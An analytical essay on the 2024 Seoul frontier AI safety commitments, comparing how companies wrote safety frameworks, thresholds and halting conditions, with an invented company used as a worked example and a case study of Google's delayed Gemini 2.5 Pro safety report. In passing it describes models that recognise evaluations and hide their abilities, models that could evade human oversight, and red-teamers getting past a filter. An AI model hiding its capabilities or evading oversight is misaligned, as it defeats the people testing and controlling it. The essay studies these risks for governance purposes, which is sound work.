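In paragraph V the companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the preceding commitments. They also promise to contribute to, and take into account, best practice, international standards and the science of risk assessment. Published research, specialist staff and work on standards would all be evidence of compliance, but the paragraph sets no minimum.

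The second outcome consists only of paragraph VI, in which companies commit to adhere to the first five paragraphs, keep their internal governance under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. A company that published a framework and then ignored it would break this commitment. The evidence is mostly internal, in budgets, minutes and job descriptions, and the company decides what resources are sufficient. The Seoul text does not require the board approval or outside verification that the British menu had recommended. The forum commentator noted which companies already complied with each paragraph, but set aside V and VI as "too meta to evaluate".

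Under paragraph VII, companies will be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six paragraphs, with two exemptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, such as the details of a test about pathogens. They may also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only where disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The second exemption is narrower than a general right to keep trade secrets, because a company is supposed to weigh the public's interest against its own before using it. However, the company makes this judgment privately and does not have to list what it withholds.

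Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate". Britain co-wrote the text, but none of the twenty signatories is headquartered there, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from its American parent. A company could still treat Britain's institute as a trusted actor, but British ministers gained no firmer claim on unreleased models in Seoul than they had at Bletchley.

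Paragraph VIII is the easiest to satisfy. A company must explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders in assessing its models' risks, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking that it follows the framework. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so, but the duty still has some use because the company has to disclose this.

### An invented model, taken through all eight paragraphs

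Larkfield, an imaginary American signatory, has nearly finished a new frontier model. Its framework has a threshold for biology: the model must not give a novice "substantial help" towards a biological weapon. To test this, Larkfield recruits people with no laboratory training and asks them to plan the work. Those with only a search engine get 20% of the steps right, while those who also have the model, with its safeguards switched off, get 55% right. Larkfield adds a filter to block dangerous requests, and its red-teamers get past it in 3 of 200 attempts.

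| Paragraph | What the text fixes | What it leaves to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assessment | Larkfield assesses the risk before release | Which tests to run, whether to start during training, whether outsiders take part |
| II. Thresholds | It sets thresholds for severe risks and checks the model against them | Whether biology is among those risks, where the threshold lies, whether 55% exceeds it |
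| III. Mitigations | It explains how it will choose and apply protections | Which protections, and how strong they are |
| IV. Halt | It goes no further unless it judges the residual risk to be below the threshold | Whether 3 failures in 200 are few enough |
| V. Investment | It keeps improving its tests and protections | How much to spend |
| VI. Accountability | It gives named roles and resources to the work | Who decides, and whether that person also runs the product launch |
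| VII. Transparency | It publishes how it did all this, apart from exempt information | What counts as exempt, and what to tell the US government privately |
| VIII. Outsiders | It explains what part outsiders played | Whether they played any |

The outcome depends mostly on the second and fourth rows. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with an appropriate base case. Compared with a search engine, Larkfield's model adds 35 percentage points, which most people would call substantial. But a competitor might already sell a model that gets novices to 50%. If Larkfield used that model as its base case, its own model would add only five points and would not reach the threshold, so paragraph IV would not apply. Either base case is consistent with the Seoul text.

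If Larkfield takes the stricter view and accepts that the model has reached the threshold, it must then decide whether the filter is adequate. One executive says that a real attacker would need many successful requests in a row, and that the company would probably close the account first. Another replies that an attacker can try thousands of times from many accounts. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text gives no basis for choosing between them. If the second executive wins, Larkfield cannot release the model as it stands. It can continue developing the model if it expects a better filter to bring the risk down, but must stop development if it concludes that no filter or other protection will do so.

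Larkfield could also raise the threshold from "substantial help" to "enough help to complete every step", publish an update stating that its understanding of the risk had improved, and release the model the same afternoon. Critics would notice, and some customers might too, so a company that cares about its reputation would hesitate. At this point, the commitments provide little protection beyond that hesitation. Larkfield would have more reason to hesitate if the original threshold had been a number, such as a doubling of the novices' score, because everyone could then see how far the company had moved it.

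### The governments' own promise on thresholds

Larkfield would have less freedom if governments had set a biology threshold themselves. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the European Union undertook on 22 May to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They singled out the ability to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Their stated "ambition" was to develop proposals "for consideration" before the summit in France.

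The UK government announced this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", which is firmer than what the ministers had signed. Donelan said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set those at which risks become severe. China joined the discussions but did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu had promised to set thresholds. Raman and colleagues saw the ministers' plan as a sign that regulators were interested in challenging the limits that companies set for themselves.

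The work that followed was mostly consultation. In *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked the public, among other things, what governments should require of systems that exceed a threshold. It also helped to survey 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts generally opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone or to governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce, and they worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them. Most thought that a company should publicly disclose when a model exceeds a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do or how to justify a particular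 threshold. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good tool, so it may overstate support for them.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session on thresholds near Paris. Its programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentioned the ministers' ambition. The organisers left with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

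By then the hosts' priorities had changed. Soon after Seoul, French officials told the Washington think tank CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris summit (*The AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Transformer's angry commentary, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, accuses the summit of ignoring the Seoul promises "entirely". That is slightly unfair, given the side event, but the ministers' proposals do not seem to have materialised. Britain, which had led the work on thresholds, declined to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

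There was also a scientific obstacle. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that November noted that there were still no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking capabilities to them. At the expert session in Paris, one good reply to this sort of caution had been that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

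Governments returned to the idea in September 2026 with the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could bring states together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The leaders did not define these thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of supporters, although all but China had signed the Seoul statement.

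### A "historic first", and Bengio's condition

The UK government called the companies' commitments a "historic first". Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, said more precisely that so many leading companies from so many parts of the world had never before agreed to the same commitments on AI safety. That breadth was new, and so was a joint promise to halt that included a Chinese company. But Ritchie and colleagues note that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. For those three, Seoul mainly turned company policy into a promise to governments. The change was much greater for a company like Samsung or Zhipu, which had not signed the American pledges either.

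The British technology ministry also used the phrase to deflect questions. For Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), a reporter asked when the ministry would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access to models. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first.

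In the government's announcement, Bengio supported the pledge but said that regulation must accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, said that the commitments helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, emphasised that even without a law, the commitments could speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether each company was doing enough.

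The close reading supports Bengio. Garfinkel's hope is realistic for the parts that companies publish, because anyone can compare two sets of thresholds. But the public cannot judge Larkfield's decision about its filter without the figure of 3 in 200, and Larkfield may withhold it if it decides publishing it would encourage attackers. Under the commitments, the US government would see the figure only if Larkfield thought it appropriate to share. A law could entitle a regulator to ask for it.

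## 2024 and 2025: how companies turned the promise into written frameworks

Three of the Seoul signatories already had detailed policies when they signed, as METR noted in August 2024. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, according to the version list on its *Frontier safety* page. Others wrote theirs as the Paris summit deadline approached. Meta dated its first framework 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft published one the same month.

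### How a framework works

A framework starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to mass harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version of its policy, works backwards from an outcome the company has to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then describes a route to that outcome, in which a small group learns enough science to carry out complex laboratory work. Finally, it lists the abilities that would let a model help such a group, and testers look for these. Examples include graduate-level biology and summarising technical papers for non-experts.

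METR found in December 2025 that most companies cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar consensus, with autonomous behaviour in place of AI research automation. Companies differ on other dangers. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit these criteria, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

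A capability threshold is the point at which a company commits to stronger protections. OpenAI sets two for each danger, "High" and "Critical". A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind adds alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, similar to the buffers British officials had suggested.

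Few thresholds are numerical. Magic, which builds coding models, set one that a model reaches if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. xAI also uses a figure, but to measure refusals. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model that could explain how to make a weapon would pass if it usually declined to, so the figure doesn't show what a thief would gain by stealing the weights.

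Testers then have to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software. If it plans to release the weights, it should also train the model further for the dangerous task, because outsiders could do the same. Automated tests come first, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and red-teaming by experts, can follow. OpenAI treats the results of even thorough testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

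This work is harder when models recognise that they are being tested. Meta checks whether models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and keeps some of its tests from the teams that train the models. If a model hides its ability, OpenAI either finds a method that overcomes the hiding or assumes a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

Google DeepMind sets the protection for model weights using a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. For biology it recommends "level 2+", which is designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost, but warns that the whole field would have to adopt that level. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable",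 which allows it to limit protection because of cost.

Customers mostly encounter the deployment safeguards: refusals, filters, identity checks, monitoring and suspended accounts. Showing that these are good enough is harder. OpenAI's staff assign a safeguard to each way harm could occur and decide beforehand how effective the safeguard must be. At its main thresholds, Google DeepMind requires a "safety case", a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

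As an illustration, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of biological questions called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. The second figure is low, although Meta may raise it for more capable models. OpenAI's policy has no such general figure. A critique posted online, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the policy's measures against misuse "fine directions" but said it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

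The conditions for halting apply when safeguards fall short, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, was unusually specific about what the company would do then. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, the company would replace the released model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until it met the security standard.

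At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. This wording doesn't require the safeguards to be built, though another passage requires working safeguards during development. Google DeepMind lets development continue past a misuse threshold as long as it judges the model's weights secure enough. It requires deployment safeguards only for release outside the company.

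At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may accept any remaining risk, while a committee of the board oversees the process. Employees can report breaches and ask for a summary of the tests. Meta assigns responsibility for these decisions to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". All three provide for outside experts to test or advise when the company thinks it appropriate, but none lets an outsider block a release.

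The last part of a framework covers how it will be revised. Google DeepMind and Meta promise a review at least once a year. Anthropic has revised its policy more often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision makes sense in a young science, but an outsider who wants to check a release must first establish which version applied at the time.

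### What twelve frameworks contain

In its December 2025 comparison, METR recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve published frameworks included.

| Element | Included in | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
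| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Revision | 12 | None |

Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements. They are also the only ones that combine thresholds with commitments to halt both development and release, which are the core of what companies promised in Seoul. Amazon comes close, promising not to release a model whose risks it cannot control, but it does not promise to stop developing one.

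Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote about the problems its customers are likely to have. The risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Instead of setting thresholds, it lists protections that apply however capable the model is, such as multifactor authentication, blocklists, filters and human review. This is a reasonable security policy for a company that does not expect to build the world's most capable model, but Cohere does not say what it would do if it built one.

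Nvidia's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and large-scale discrimination. It sorts models into risk categories by their capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Nvidia will at first give only essential staff access to its weights.

Naver's document covers loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons. The company says it should deploy a system only if the safeguards have proved effective. It adds that "in theory" there may be special-purpose systems it should not deploy, but it gives no threshold for identifying them.

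METR's counts show only whether an element is present, so a weak clause counts as much as a strong one. The nine companies counted as having conditions for halting deployment include Naver, whose clause is qualified by "in theory", and xAI, whose condition is a refusal rate. Outside raters have since graded the quality of the documents. METR also chose the elements, and by its own account it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so the table partly measures how closely companies followed METR's model. The gaps are more informative than the totals. For example, only seven companies wrote that they would try to draw out a model's full ability, and without that effort a company may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

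### One danger, four different lines

All six of the fuller frameworks address biological weapons, but their thresholds differ. The table compares four of the frameworks, using the first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), as METR quotes it, and the versions already described for the other three.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | Compared with | Decisive words |
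|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance that enables the novice to create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, main threshold | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, High | In one scenario, small groups of low or moderate skill | In its experiments, textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Could "substantially contribute" to an attack |
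| Microsoft, High | A person with, for example, a science education; or an expert working on a novel threat | No baseline in the definition | "Meaningful uplift" |

Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, shows how much this matters. Its untrained volunteers got 20% of the steps right with a search engine, 50% with a competitor's model and 55% with Larkfield's own model.

If a search engine stands in for the tools of 2021, Larkfield's model adds 35 percentage points when measured against OpenAI's baseline, and the same against Google DeepMind's. In an experiment of the kind Meta describes, the control group could use the competitor's model, which leaves a gain of only five points. The result would be a serious finding for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but might be a minor one for Meta. Meta's document is not quite consistent here, because it chooses which catastrophes to cover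 based on what people could do without general-purpose AI.

The rating can also depend on the type of user each framework assumes. If Larkfield's volunteers had science degrees, they would match both OpenAI's novice and Microsoft's medium-skilled actor. If they had no science degrees, Microsoft would probably class them as low-skilled. Microsoft rates a model Critical, its top level, if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for low-skilled actors, so the same score from less educated volunteers could lead to a more severe rating. Google DeepMind describes its attackers by their resources and does not specify how much biology they know.

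None of the four definitions attaches a number to "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantially". An increase from 20% to 55% is large enough for anyone to notice, but the volunteers still got 45% of the steps wrong, and a person who fails at one essential step has no weapon. An OpenAI employee who stressed "meaningful" would say the model had reached High, while a colleague who stressed "enables" could say it had not. Microsoft faces a similar choice on its scale, where "some assistance" to an expert is only Medium.

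Google DeepMind's wording could apply to a model earlier, because expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it would add ten expected deaths a year, even though an attack would remain very unlikely. This counts as harm "at severe scale" if the phrase describes the attack, but might not if it describes the expected deaths. The first reading seems more natural, and it makes the threshold strict.

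Of these differences, the baseline probably matters most over time. If each new model is compared only with existing ones, ten releases that each add five points could take a novice from 20% to 70% without any one showing a large gain. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's captures the total increase. OpenAI had already found one product close to the threshold before applying safeguards, and in June 2025 it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High.

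A fixed baseline also becomes a problem as freely available models improve. Almost every new model will look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, including models that add nothing to what an attacker can already download. Companies have dealt with this mainly through provisions about their competitors.

### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

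A less conspicuous provision lacks those conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary release decision, without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so an attentive reader might still notice the change.

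Google DeepMind routinely makes this comparison in its assessment. If other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, it considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. It may also lower its recommended security for weights if comparable public models have weaker protection. In its framework, it does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the competitor. Anthropic's version 2.2 included a milder comparison, requiring its red-teamers to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools".

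The argument for these provisions is that a strict filter on OpenAI's model will mostly inconvenience honest biologists if an attacker can download an unprotected model that is just as good. Google DeepMind argues that some mitigations reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. A company that is alone in keeping expensive safeguards may lose customers to a careless competitor without making the world safer.

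However, the argument assumes that the two models are equivalent, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether they are. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would also still allow large reductions in safeguards. Suppose one company's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, a second's stops 90% and a third's stops 50%. The first two could both drop to 51% and still be more protective than the third. An attacker would then have three poorly guarded models to consult, and could use each to check the others' mistakes. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent this if its staff consider the combined effect of every company's decisions and not just their own.

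The Seoul text makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless, but a company that measures marginal risk from the start, as Google DeepMind largely does, stays within its wording. OpenAI's clause on competitors is harder to reconcile with the text because its biology threshold measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and a competitor's carelessness doesn't change that comparison. If OpenAI weakened its filter, the model's residual risk by that measure would rise, and paragraph IV allows a company to continue only if the residual risk stays below the threshold.

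OpenAI could rely on the sentence in the Seoul text that lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement. The text therefore probably permits both kinds of provision, but they fit poorly with its purpose. The signatories promised to identify risks that would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and a risk of mass death doesn't become tolerable because another company has already imposed it.

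### Two cases in which a framework changed conduct

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and for the first time applied the stricter protections of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but said it was applying the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for earlier models.

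ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard, in the policy that METR quotes, required Anthropic to map how someone could catastrophically misuse the model and to build several layers of defence. Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix successful attacks quickly, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk. The security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. Among state-sponsored programmes, it covered only those that use broad, untargeted techniques, which excluded a foreign intelligence service trying to steal this particular model.

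This is good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. Anthropic had defined the threshold before the model existed, and uncertainty about the test results was enough to trigger burdensome measures. It is weaker evidence about whether a framework would make a company halt, because Anthropic had the protections ready and put the model on sale the same day, so it never had to choose between its policy and a product. Anthropic also judged for itself whether its safeguards met the standard. The wording left it some room, since it covered attackers who could "consistently" obtain dangerous help. Larkfield's filter, which failed in 3 of 200 attempts, might well have passed.

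OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions, even during training and evaluation.

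Under version 2, OpenAI halts further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in August it stopped only some of the work. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", or that the new controls were the safeguards it needed to specify. But the announcement does not present those controls as a completed standard for Critical models, and Anthropic had treated the same kind of uncertainty as enough to trigger its full standard. Even so, OpenAI restricted its own researchers because of a threshold in a published document and told the public within a day, and Seoul's critics could reasonably have doubted that it would do either.

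### The frameworks in 2026

OpenAI seems to have kept version 2 of its framework, since its August announcement repeats that version's definition of the Critical cyber threshold almost word for word. Microsoft issued a new version of its framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), in February and expects to keep revising it significantly. Anthropic replaced its policy the same month with version 3, which dropped the company's promise to pause, and had reached version 3.4 by November.

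Google DeepMind's version 3.1, published on 17 April, is mostly stricter than version 3.0. In September 2025, with version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its main thresholds to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment, which risked neglecting models just below those thresholds. Version 3.1 therefore adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them covers biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and models that reach it need a review of the remaining risk before release. The company also raised the recommended security for its misuse thresholds from level 2 to level 2+.

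Its treatment of models that might escape control is harder to compare. Version 3.0 had two illustrative levels, the second for a model that could undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs. Version 3.1 makes the first a tracked level with regular risk assessments and no longer lists the second as a separate level.

Meta changed its framework the most. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes Meta's April update as "significantly updated and more rigorous", and much of the update supports that description. The new framework adds loss of control as a danger, names the responsible officials, protects staff who report breaches and commits Meta to publishing a safety report for each frontier release. Meta also lowered the main threshold for calling a model dangerous. Previously, a model reached the top level only if it could "uniquely enable"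 an attack, which almost no model could do once a competitor had a similar one. Now, for most purposes, a model only has to be able to "substantially contribute" to one.

However, the consequences of reaching a threshold became milder. According to Meta's change log, the instruction for a Critical model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is partly relabelling, because staff already had to reduce a High model's risk to moderate under the old policy, and the new one still forbids further development of a Critical model until safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. But in the 2025 version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a Critical model's risks, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The 2026 version keeps the sentence but omits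 "stop development and". More of Meta's models will now trigger the policy, but an outsider who wants to hold Meta to a promise to halt development has to piece that promise together from several conditions, each of which Meta assesses itself.

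## 2025: which companies kept their promises

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by the non-profit METR, included frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories, although xAI's was still a draft. xAI completed its framework later that year, and Nvidia's first framework brought METR's count to twelve by December.

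| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework out by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft in early 2025, full version later that year | xAI |
| First framework later in 2025 | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

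METR treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised how it already governed AI, without a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other appliance rather than in a data centre. Neither document is what the companies promised. The promise to publish applied to every signatory, although IBM and Samsung could argue that the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models and that they were not building any. Cohere was in much the same position and at least published something in response to the promise.

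The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reached a harsher verdict nine days after the deadline. It graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled all components of the promise. METR listed frameworks from ten of the same sixteen. The two counts are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project checked whether each company had done everything it had promised. The Midas Project marked Meta and xAI as falling short even though both had published something.

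Six of the original signatories had no framework on METR's list, counting IBM and Samsung, and the Midas Project gave six companies an F. If these were the same six, then four others published frameworks that the Midas Project considered incomplete, and six passed. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and the reviewers found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

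The laggards have made little visible progress since. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so it may have one that only officials can read. That would satisfy the code but not the Seoul commitment, which was to publish a framework.

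Zhipu's position partly reflects Chinese regulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese rules require providers of public-facing generative AI to pass a security assessment before release, but that the rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. Zhipu can therefore comply without deciding how much help with a biological weapon would be too much. It could copy the safety framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025, which uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

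Seventeen Chinese companies also signed domestic commitments in December 2024, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The signatories included Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which signed in Seoul. All seventeen promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A count of Seoul frameworks therefore understates what Chinese developers have promised, and it doesn't show what they have done.

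### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, described it as its most capable model yet, and let anyone use it for free. It did not publish a model card reporting its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 9 April 2025) said the omission appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and in Seoul.

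By then Google had offered two explanations for the missing model card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch the next day that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". Google had given the British safety institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate. When Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested this one, Google did not answer.

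Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, along with a "preview" version that PauseAI, a campaign group, considers essentially the same model. The six-page card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It published a longer technical report in late June, but according to PauseAI none of the reports Google issued that spring named the testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

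Sixty British lawmakers then signed an open letter, which PauseAI published in August. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable, and name the agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

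Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI [the AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Fortune had failed to get this answer in April.

The Seoul text supports only part of the lawmakers' charge, though their anger is understandable. PauseAI relied on two paragraphs. Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it. Google said in April that it had done so, and nobody has produced evidence that it had not. The paragraph doesn't require the company to publish the assessment before deployment, and PauseAI accused Google only of violating the paragraph's "spirit".

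The "experimental" label is a poor excuse. A model that anyone in the world can use for free is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word, and the label doesn't make it less useful to someone seeking help with a weapon. But the UK and South Korean governments never defined "deploying", so the lawmakers asked Google to define it.

Google had also affirmed in Seoul that it would follow current best practices, including public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. It was plainly slow to report, but the Seoul text sets no deadline, so a company that publishes after three weeks can argue that it technically complied. The White House pledge of 2023 is slightly more useful to a critic because it lists what a report should contain: the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. A report with too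 little detail could fall short of that pledge, but it sets no deadline either, so publishing late would not break it.

PauseAI has a better case under paragraph VIII, which commits a company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of its models. Google did not say whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked, and PauseAI considers this an explicit violation. Google could argue that the paragraph refers to its models in general, so a general account of how it uses outside testers would be enough, and that nothing in it obliges a company to answer journalists. The wording allows that reading, but the paragraph would then be nearly useless, because a reader could learn that Google sometimes uses outside testers but not whether they had tested the model on sale.

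Google also could not easily rely on paragraph VII's exemptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information, because it named the institute in August with no apparent harm and could presumably have done so in March. If paragraph VIII applies to each model, Google probably broke it for five months. Nobody has shown that Google broke paragraph I.

Public pressure partly worked. After two Fortune articles and a letter from sixty lawmakers, the public learned that the institute had tested the model, but not when the tests took place, what the testers could do with the model, or what they found.

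OpenAI also released Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks before publishing the system card. Nolan also reported that OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model"; OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were stronger on many benchmarks. That reason is more defensible than Google's claim that its model was "experimental", since the White House and Seoul texts cover only frontier models. It also shows how much a company gains by deciding for itself which models are at the frontier. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised its brevity.

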